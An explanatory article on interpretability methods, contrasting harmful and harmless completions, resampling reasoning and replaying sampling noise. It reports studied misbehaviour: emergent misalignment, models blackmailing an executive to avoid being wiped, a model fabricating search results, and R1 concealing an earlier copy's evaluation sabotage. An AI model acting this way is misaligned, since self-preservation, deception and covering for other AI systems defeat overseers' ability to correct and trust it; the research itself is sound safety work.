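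An edit can also change more than the analyst intended. Removing "I really need this to work" removes the user's hope, but it also makes the prompt shorter and less personal. To control for this, the analyst can replace the remark with a neutral one of similar length, such as "I ran this on my laptop". If false reports become as rare as they did when the remark was removed, the change in length or personal tone probably wasn't the cause.

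Rewriting with a language model has similar side effects, because it may tidy the grammar or change the tone along with the intended property. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that these side effects can badly bias estimates of what a reward model rewards. The proposed method rewrites each response twice, first to change the property and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels much of the bias, since both have been through the rewriting model.

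The scoring model can be wrong too. Suppose a political classifier treats any mention of Trump as a sign that an article leans right. Masking "Trump" in the headline would lower the score by changing the article's subject, even if its slant stayed the same. Sampling more responses would make the estimated score more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Searching for the edit that moves the score most makes the problem worse, because the search can select edits that exploit the classifier's mistakes. People could catch many of these errors by reading a sample of responses to both prompts without knowing which prompt produced each one.

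## Comparing harmful and harmless completions of the same prompt

A model that samples its output may answer a prompt harmfully in one run and harmlessly in the next. The two responses make a convenient target and foil because they come from the same model and prompt. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used such pairs to look for the internal concepts that made OpenAI models more likely to respond badly.

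### Emergent misalignment

One of the behaviours they studied is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in a narrow subject makes it behave badly in unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives another example. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o started its list with freelance work. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, it started with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

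*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health and law. Training on correct answers did not cause it. The paper suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. On this account, malicious characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate them in other ways too.

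### Sparse autoencoder latents

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a set of 2.1 million. Each direction belongs to one latent, which researchers interpret by reading the texts that activate it most and listing the tokens whose output vectors are closest to its direction. They test a latent's effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token, or subtracting it to suppress the latent.

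Wang and colleagues measured each latent's average activation on 44 prompts before and after the bad training. They steered the model with the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. A latent can become more active without affecting the behaviour. This search also needs a well-behaved version of the model for comparison.

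Latents are useful units of explanation because many prompts share them. We can average a latent's score over any set of prompts, whereas we can average the score for a word like "dog" only over prompts that contain it. Latents are imperfect units, though, because each may cover only part of a concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an autoencoder may learn separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. If an autoencoder split threatening language into five latents that each contributed 0.3 to a harmful response, a single latent that contributed 1.0 would rank above all of them, even though their total was 1.5.

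### Scoring a latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method works as follows:

1. Sample a model's responses to a prompt until there is one with the bad behaviour and one without it.
2. For each latent and each prompt token, estimate how much ablating the latent would lower the log-probability of the bad response.
3. Average these estimates over the prompt tokens.
4. Do the same for the good response, and subtract.
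5. Average the differences over many pairs of responses and rank the latents.

Let L be a response's loss, which is its negative log-probability. Let a(t) be the activations at prompt token t, m the average activations over a large set of prompts, and d(i) the direction of latent i. Ablating the latent means replacing a(t) · d(i) with its average value, m · d(i). The effect is

L(latent ablated) − L(actual run),

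which is positive if the response becomes less probable without the latent. Measuring this directly would take at least one forward pass per latent. With 2 million latents and 35 pairs of responses, that is 140 million passes. The method therefore estimates the effect from a gradient, as attribution patching does. Writing g(t) for the gradient of L with respect to a(t),

score(i, t) = −( g(t) · d(i) ) × ( (a(t) − m) · d(i) ).

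The first bracket is negative if strengthening the latent would make the response more probable. The second is positive if the latent's direction is more strongly present than average. The minus sign in front makes the score positive when both are true. Here is an invented example for a prompt with one token:

| Latent | Activation above average | Gradient, bad response | Gradient, good response | Score, bad | Score, good | Difference |
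|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 2.0 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Giving advice | 5.0 | −0.30 | −0.28 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Hacking | 0.0 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

"Outrage" adds 1.0 to the log-ratio of the two responses, which multiplies the odds of the bad response over the good one by 2.7. "Giving advice" has the highest score for the bad response, but its score for the good one is almost as high. "Hacking" would have a large effect if it were active, but it is inactive and scores zero. A method that used only gradients would have ranked it first because its gradients are the largest.

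A score can also be positive because both brackets switch sign, which happens when a latent that would discourage the bad response is less active than average. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent that could play this role. It is linked to the model's usual helpful manner, and training on bad advice reduced its activation more than that of any other latent. Amplifying such a latent should make the bad behaviour rarer, so we can't tell from a high score alone whether amplifying a latent will increase or reduce the behaviour.

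As a shortcut, the method also uses the projection of the activations onto a latent's direction instead of the latent's own activation. Because these directions overlap, a latent can get a high score while it is inactive. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the first latent has an activation of 5, the first latent adds 3 to the projection onto the second latent's direction.

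The method scores only prompt tokens, so it also misses latents that become active later, for example after the model has written its first hostile sentence.

Like gradient times input, the estimate assumes a constant gradient, so a latent whose effect has levelled off can score near zero even if ablating it would make the response much less probable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in such estimates to the way later layers respond to the change. They propose a check that compares the estimate with the next term in the approximation:

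unreliability = |second-order term| / |first-order estimate|.

If the estimate is 0.8 and the second-order term is −0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.2 and the unreliability is 0.75. An unreliability near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Each latent needs its own second-order calculation, so the check would be more practical for a shortlist of 100 latents than for all 2 million.

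### Bad health advice and undue validation

In the first case, Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model trained to give inaccurate health information, which had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses and took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. Many had directions close to words such as "outrage" (the top latent), "murdering" (second) and "fraudulent" (fourth).

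The second case was a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Here they used 148 pairs and again took the top 100 latents.

They then tested the latents by steering, suppressing each one in the misbehaving model and amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved model. In the first case, GPT-5 graded the new responses. Many latents could make the bad behaviour rarer or more common. For comparison, they chose another 100 latents in each case by the difference in activation between the two models. In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

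Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, give another reason to doubt activation differences. They steered four open models with 126 latents chosen by hand from those whose activation had changed most, and 25 of these latents caused misalignment. The size of a latent's activation change did not predict how well steering with it worked.

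However, comparing the two lists doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attribution itself, because only the attribution method used responses already sorted into good and bad. A simpler method would compare the latents' activations on the misbehaving model's good and bad responses. If that worked equally well, most of the benefit would have come from the sorted pairs.

### The "provocative" latent

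The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. The tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", and the web text that activates it most strongly is emotional political argument. Steering with it made responses aggressive and extreme, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent.

It also had the strongest effect of any latent on either list when amplified, increasing misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. The first figure is almost certainly in percentage points, since the model showed no misaligned behaviour before steering, and the second probably is too. The largest of many measured effects tends to be an overestimate. But this latent had already ranked first by attribution before any steering, so its position is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

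A shared latent is more surprising for these two behaviours than it would be for two kinds of threat. The two behaviours may share one because both involve an emphatic tone. If a user complains about a colleague, the validating reply "That is utterly unacceptable" sounds much like an angry political post. We could test this explanation on calm responses that validate a false belief. If the latent contributes little to those, it probably affects the tone more than whether the model agrees.

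### What steering leaves open

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that steering can show that a latent is sufficient for a behaviour in some context, but may bypass the computation that would normally activate it. For example, Vetter and colleagues found that amplifying one latent made Gemma 3 27B misaligned in 62% of its responses, although training on bad advice had produced at most 35%. The latent can cause misalignment, but the steering result doesn't show how much it contributed to the misalignment produced by training.

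Suppressing a latent comes closer to testing whether the behaviour depended on it. But if the latent is 2 points above its average and steering subtracts 10, it ends up 8 points below average. That may prevent bad responses even if the original 2 points contributed little to them. Replacing the latent's value with its average, as in the scoring formula, would be a better test.

Amplifying and suppressing a latent can also lead to different conclusions about its role. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues found that suppressing the latent that best caused misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment across subjects. OpenAI found that amplifying several latents linked to helpful answers could correct misaligned models, but suppressing them had only a limited ability to cause misalignment.

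A latent that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects on behaviour. Successful steering with the "provocative" direction is therefore weak evidence that the model represents provocation along that direction.

None of this explains why a particular response was harmful. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's rankings are averages over 35 or 148 pairs, so a latent can rank first even if it contributed nothing to some of the responses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish the average effect of an intervention from a claim about what would have happened in one specific case. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on models' internals and found that about half could be read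 as stronger than the evidence supported.

The latents also can't explain why sampling produced one response instead of the other, because each latent had the same activations on the prompt in both cases. They can explain only how likely a bad response was. To test a latent's role for one prompt, we could ablate it on that prompt, sample many responses and see whether the rate of bad ones falls.

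The results also don't show that the model had an aim. A model that wanted to harm its user should give calm, plausible bad advice when that would work best, while a model with an overactive "provocative" latent might just rant. Wang and colleagues found that amplifying the "toxic persona" latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, so even that latent doesn't produce every kind of harm.

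Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model turns into an evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 prompts were to the bad training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's response tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result. They also found that misalignment was on average 52.5% lower when the same training content was written as code instead of advice.

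These findings are compatible with latents that represent characters, since a prompt that resembles the training data may activate them more strongly. But they are evidence against a general malicious aim, which should depend less on that resemblance.

### Why the responses should be the model's own

Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend on-policy text, meaning responses that the model sampled. Attribution is meant to identify what caused a response. If a researcher writes "Rob a bank" into a well-behaved model's answer, the method still produces scores, but the researcher caused that text. The scores show only which latents made the text more or less probable, which may be useful for steering but doesn't explain anything the model did.

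If a person wrote the harmful response and the model wrote the harmless one, the difference in attribution would reflect the person's style as well as the harm. Using the model's own text for both avoids this, but the responses can still differ in length or subject. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of those differences only if they vary from pair to pair. If the harmful responses are usually shorter, the average will still reflect length.

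The requirement makes rare behaviour slow to study. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, finding each bad example takes 10,000 samples on average. The requirement also rules out prompts that always lead to bad responses, because they provide no foil. The latents that matter when a model misbehaves only some of the time may differ from those that matter when it always does.

### From latents to training text

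Contrasting good and bad responses can also help trace misalignment to the training examples that caused it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each test question and had another model score them for alignment. They weighted each response by its score minus the average for that question. If three responses scored 8, 8 and 2, for example, their weights would be 2, 2 and −4. The weights add up to zero, so anything the responses share, such as being in English, tends to cancel out. They then ranked the training examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the weighted gradient of the responses.

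To check the ranking, they retrained the model without some of the examples. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on bad career advice gave misaligned responses about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples ranked most influential lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made little difference. Rankings from other models usually worked less well, so which examples matter most depends partly on the model. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks training examples by their effect on emergent misalignment and checks the ranking by retraining.

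Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, went down to single tokens in the training answers. Their contrast is between two models instead of two responses:

score(token) = log p(token after training) − log p(token before training).

A high score means that training on bad medical advice made the token much more probable in its context. In Llama 3.1 8B, few of the highest-scoring tokens were medical terms. Words that make advice sound certain or harmless, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", made up 5.3% of all tokens but received 12.9% of the total score among the top 1% of tokens.

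Masud and Parvez then trained smaller models on the same answers while masking some tokens. The masked tokens stayed in the text, but the models were not trained to predict them. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned responses.

| Model | No tokens masked | Random 40% masked | Highest-scoring 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |

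These are 23-fold and 36-fold reductions, calculated from the raw counts. They show that the highest-scoring tokens matter, but not that confident wording causes misalignment, because the mask covered 40% of all tokens and only a small share of those were confident words. In Qwen, being harder to predict also largely explained the confident words' high scores. Masking only these words would be a more direct test.

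The masked models may also have learned less from the bad advice in general. High-scoring tokens tend to be hard to predict, so masking them removes more of the training signal than masking the same number at random. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this, and that they trained only one model per condition. There is some evidence against this explanation. Compared with random masking, masking the top tokens made the Llama model 3.7 times as uncertain about the confident words but only 1.3 times as uncertain about medical terms.

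To find the kind of text from which models might have learned the latents, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 latents able to cause misalignment. They found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, even after GPT-4o mini had edited them into answers to suitable questions. But when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, training on them made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's responses misaligned, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but training on documents that strongly activate a latent won't necessarily cause the behaviour that the latent can produce.

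## Resampling the continuation from chosen points

When a model samples its output, each response is one of many it could have produced for the same prompt. To find out where a response went wrong, we can keep its opening, discard the rest and have the model finish it many times. Doing this from successive points shows how the probability of each outcome changed as the text grew.

Suppose 40% of a model's summaries falsely report that a program passed its tests. We take one false summary and sample many continuations from the end of each sentence. If 40% of the continuations sampled after the first sentence report a pass, compared with 45% after the second and 95% after the third, then the third sentence largely settled the outcome, even if the original summary went on for six more sentences.

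### Tokens where the answer forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, restarted GPT-3.5's responses at every token:

1. Generate one response to a question.
2. At each position, list up to ten of the likeliest tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
3. Put each of these tokens in that position and sample 30 continuations.
4. Have a second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extract the final answer from each continuation.
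5. Average the answers, weighting them by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one from the start and for more than 30 tokens. Then the response mentioned Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year, and nearly every continuation from that point gave her as the answer. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last, so measuring it only at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

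This is useful for contrastive attribution because it supplies a target and a foil, "Mia" and "Robin", at the position where the choice mattered. But the deciding token can be trivial. In a word problem whose answer was 21, the most likely answer after one phrase was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". Attributing the preference for the bracket would probably identify reasons of grammar or style, which don't explain the arithmetic.

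The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. It was 43% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These figures are rough because each task had only 30 questions. The method used about a million tokens per response, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5.

An abrupt change doesn't mean the outcome depended on passing through that point. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing a piece of reasoning with starting from scratch, using the same total computation for each. A fresh start failed to reproduce the value of continuing from a point in the reasoning in only 1 of 178 comparisons. So "Mia" may have settled this response, but the model could have reached the same answer by other routes.

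### The effect of a sentence

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at great length, so researchers usually restart them at sentences or paragraphs. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the effect of a step as

effect = P(outcome | text including the step) − P(outcome | text before the step).

In one geometry problem, two of the model's sentences look about equally important on the page but had different effects on its chance of reaching its final, correct answer. The first suggested that it might have made "an error in the problem setup", and the chance didn't change. The second, which came later, suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led the model to find a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

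Language models can't reliably tell which reasoning steps strongly affect the final answer by reading them. In a small Qwen model's solutions to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of the steps changed the probability of the final answer by clearly more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked four models to find these steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum achievable given the measurement noise.

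With 50 continuations from each point and an outcome that occurs half of the time, the estimated difference in the outcome's frequency between two neighbouring points has a standard error of 10 percentage points. A response with hundreds of steps will therefore show many large jumps by chance, so Du and colleagues look for lasting shifts across the whole series instead of testing each step separately.

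More continuations would help, but generating them takes a lot of compute. At 100 per sentence, a response with 80 sentences needs 8,000. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, consider thorough resampling too compute-intensive for very large models or very long reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also cites the compute required as a drawback, and instead measures how earlier parts of the reasoning affected the later sentences that the model wrote. This approach is closer to the attribution methods for fixed responses, and it doesn't show which other responses were possible.

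### Blackmail and self-preservation

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a company. It reads that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe it in seven minutes, at 5pm, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Macar and colleagues asked whether these sentences helped cause the blackmail.

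The researchers tested four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek R1. From each model, they collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail, then sampled 100 continuations per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the results into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

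The importance of a sentence is the difference between two sets of outcomes. Let p(o) be the share of continuations with outcome o when the sentence stays, and q(o) the share when the model writes a sentence with a different meaning in its place. Then

importance = sum over outcomes of q(o) × log( q(o) / p(o) ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original, measured by a separate language model, is below the median.

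Take an invented case with two outcomes, blackmail and no blackmail. Suppose the sentence is "Kyle's affair gives me leverage", and that 60% of continuations end in blackmail when it stays and 50% when another sentence replaces it. The importance is

0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.02.

However, the model may mention the leverage again later. Suppose it does so in 70 of the 100 continuations without the original sentence, and 46 of those 70 end in blackmail, compared with 4 of the other 30. The stricter version of the measure uses only those 30, in which the model doesn't mention the leverage again. Their blackmail rate is 13%, and the sentence's importance rises from 0.02 to 0.47.

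Macar and colleagues also count how many times they must resample before an idea stops returning, which they call its resilience. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. On the stricter measure, the importance of these sentences was about 0.001 to 0.003. If the blackmail rate is 60% and there are only two outcomes, that corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points in that rate. Two sets of 100 responses with the same true rate would give about 0.01 on average by chance, so the measured effect is no larger than noise could produce.

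Planning sentences mattered more, but only the stricter measure showed this. The original measure had shown little difference between the types of sentence. One example of a planning sentence was a proposal for an email "making it clear that his affair will be exposed".

The stricter measure selects continuations by what happens later in them, which can exaggerate importance. A model already on course to write a polite farewell doesn't need the affair as leverage, so the absence of leverage may result from that peaceful course instead of causing it. Removing every trace of a blackmail plan also nearly rules out the blackmail, because the plan is so close to the act. These problems make the planning score hard to interpret, but they make the self-preservation result more convincing, because that score stayed near zero despite a bias that should have raised it.

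Du and colleagues criticise the formula for other reasons. KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made blackmail more or less likely. It also increases when only irrelevant outcomes change, for example if polite objections replace acceptance while the blackmail rate stays the same. For a contrastive explanation, the change in the log-odds of blackmail would be easier to interpret. In the invented case, keeping the sentence raises the log-odds by 0.41 in the original comparison.

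The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. If GPT-4.1-mini misclassified 10% of responses in each direction, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8. The similarity measure can also introduce errors. "I must survive" and "The wipe can't be allowed to happen" express much the same concern, but if their measured similarity is below the threshold, the idea will count as removed even though it is still there in different wording.

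### A stated reason and a real aim

Macar and colleagues' evidence indicates that writing the self-preservation sentences did little to bring about the blackmail, so deleting such sentences from a model's reasoning would be a poor way to prevent it. They also suggest that the sentences are rationalisations that don't drive the decision, but this is a broader claim than their evidence supports.

The model could still have been trying to avoid the wipe. If it formed that aim when it read the emails, removing "My primary goal is survival" would leave the emails and the activations computed from them unchanged, so the model would still blackmail Kyle about as often. The rate would also stay about the same if the model had no such aim and was only imitating stories in which a threatened machine talks about survival, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

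Du and colleagues give a similar example from logic. A strong model may solve a problem correctly from any point in its reasoning, because it can redo whatever is missing. A step that works out part of the expression then has no measured effect, even though it is logically necessary. A low score may therefore mean only that the model would have reached the right answer anyway.

There is direct evidence that a model can settle on an answer before writing it down. Boppana and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through their reasoning. On MMLU questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before another model reading the text could. On harder science questions, the probes improved more gradually, and the model reading the text lagged less far behind them. The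 study tested only answers to multiple-choice questions, but an aim could also be present in the activations early.

Research on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested raises the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results: in one set of experiments, reasoning that mentioned a test had a limited effect on behaviour, while in others it made models refuse more often or take fewer covert actions. Training on documents about how evaluations work also made models score as safer, even though their reasoning never mentioned being tested, so an influence can change behaviour without appearing in the text.

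Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not definitive but consider it informative, because a model facing a complicated decision often has to write down its goals and conclusions to reason about them. This argument is stronger for a plan with several steps than for a goal of avoiding being wiped, which takes little reasoning to form once the model has read the emails.

### Inserted sentences

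Instead of resampling, researchers often insert a sentence into the model's reasoning and see how the model continues. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches. They tried, for example, to discourage blackmail with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For the resampled, or on-policy, version, they sampled many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

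Most of the inserted sentences hardly changed the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The table describes the text immediately after each kind of sentence. In the remaining cases, that text acknowledged the sentence but continued with the same plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
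|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. The advantage of on-policy text therefore depends on the task and on how the effect is measured.

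*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models notice tampering with their reasoning, so detection may not explain why inserted text has a weak effect. Four open models usually detected changes only slightly better than chance when warned that someone might have altered their reasoning, and no better than chance without the warning. In most tests on two of the three benchmarks, they couldn't reliably tell even when the second half of their reasoning was missing.

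It seems more likely that inserted sentences fit the context badly. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a guess that someone else might have Kyle's passcode, so it was clear what the doubt referred to. If poor fit is the problem, a handwritten sentence that named the guess might work just as well. However, Macar and colleagues gave a language model the probability of each candidate sentence, and the sentences it constructed were still less effective than resampled ones.

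### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A prompt can also influence a model's answer in ways the response doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

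They then took the first sentence of the reasoning, added it to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This is like activation patching, but with text instead of activations. If the hinted answer remains common without the hint, the transplanted sentences must be carrying the hint's influence.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint also seemed to make the model reconsider less, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On this view, the hint slightly biases many choices along the way, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, rather than the model inventing a justification for an answer it has already fixed.

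The experiment lacks a useful control. Transplanting any reasoning that ends in answer B will probably make B more likely, whether or not a hint helped produce that reasoning. Researchers could also transplant reasoning that reached B without a hint and compare the results. If B became more common in the same gradual way, the pattern would reflect reasoning towards a wrong answer in general more than the effect of hints.

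Du and colleagues found a different pattern when they left the hint in place. They gave a small Qwen model descriptions of people's behaviour and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. With a hint, only 15% did, because the model usually favoured the hinted answer from the start. The two results are compatible because a strong hint can settle the answer before the reasoning begins, and the resulting text can still carry some of the hint's influence into a prompt without the hint.

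Macar and colleagues studied bias in hiring with a form of resampling that needs less compute. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a gender and ethnicity. They collected 500 responses for each résumé and name, resampled only once from each sentence in a response, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences like "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to raise the chance of one, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

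This study also shows why counting the sentences that accompany an outcome isn't enough to explain it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

### Replaying the same draw

Resampling shows how often an outcome would occur after a change. We might instead want to know what would have happened in one particular run if the prompt had been different but the random draws had been the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) answer this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by separating the model's calculations from the sampler's randomness.

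They use a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the v with the largest z(v) + noise(v).

Over many draws, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Once the noise is fixed, the output is fixed too, so we can change the prompt or the model and reuse the same noise. Here is an invented example in which a model reports on a failed test run, with or without the user's remark "I really need this to work":

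| Token | Logit with remark | Logit without remark | Noise in run 1 | Noise in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passed | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| failed | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With the remark, "passed" scores higher than "failed" in both runs, by 2.3 to 1.9 in run 1 and 3.2 to 1.1 in run 2. Removing the remark changes the higher-scoring word only in run 1, where "failed" leads by 2.2 to 1.8. In run 2, "passed" still leads by 2.7 to 1.4.

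Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values at random from those that could have produced the observed text. In the example, "passed" won, so the noise for "failed" can't have exceeded the noise for "passed" by more than 1.0. Without the remark, "failed" would win if its noise exceeded that of "passed" by more than 0.2. This is true of 25% of the noise values that fit what happened, so 25% of runs that produced "passed" with the remark would have produced "failed" without it. A new run without the remark, with fresh noise, would produce "failed" 45% of the time.

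The second number relies on an assumption that no experiment on the model's outputs can check. Another sampler might lay the tokens end to end on a line, each as long as its probability, and pick a random point. It would choose each token with the same probability, but with three or more tokens its counterfactuals would depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. If the software that generated a response used that method, the Gumbel answer may not be what it would have generated.

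Ravfogel and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the Gumbel version. First, a change can switch the output to another token only if it raises that token's probability relative to the original token's, though other procedures also have this property. Second, the Gumbel version fits a classic model of human decisions by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each option has a fixed value plus independent noise from the same distribution. Under that model, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities, but a language model's sampler need not follow Thurstone's model.

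They used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. After editing GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, they replayed the noise for 75 sentences in which the original model had put it in Paris. About 55% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, such as a visitor "exploring the museum" who became one exploring the attractions of the city. Some of these changes may follow from the new location. Once one word differs, the model is continuing a different text, and reusing the noise no longer keeps the two versions close. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to changes in the prompt, replaying recorded noise to produce versions of a student's writing that would earn a different score.

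Replaying the noise may also answer Lewis's objection that the same history could have led to either outcome of a chance event. If the noise counts as part of the history, only one outcome was possible. We can then say that run 1 produced "passed" rather than "failed" partly because of the user's remark, whereas in run 2 the model would have written "passed" without it.

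## Testing explanations of deceptive and other concerning behaviour

The methods described so far can show what influenced a model's output and what would have changed it. When a model gives a false answer despite having the right information, people usually also want to know whether it meant to deceive them. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* classes a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. The post lists ten cases of worrying behaviour that had more benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results instead of reporting damaging ones that testers had planted. It had apparently mistaken the planted text for the kind of attack it was trained to ignore.

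### Five explanations of one false answer

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) studied a false answer of this kind in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. They gave DeepSeek R1 a simple mathematics test, along with a note that appeared to come from an earlier copy of R1. In the note, the earlier copy explained that it had replaced the questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. It had then answered "NO" to a feedback-form question about suspicious observations. After the test, R1 had to answer YES or NO to a similar question, and answered "NO" in 46.9% of runs.

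This gives us a contrast, with "NO" as the target and "YES" as the foil. Suppose an attribution method gave the highest score to the part of the note about answering "NO". The table shows how each of five simple explanations could account for that score, and what each predicts if we change the note.

| Explanation | Why that part of the note would favour "NO" | If the copy tampered for fun | If an employee tampered to prevent weapons use |
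|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion: R1 thinks the question doesn't cover the note | It is an example of a completed form | NO | NO |
| Instruction following: R1 thinks it has been told to answer "NO" | It looks like the instruction | NO | NO |
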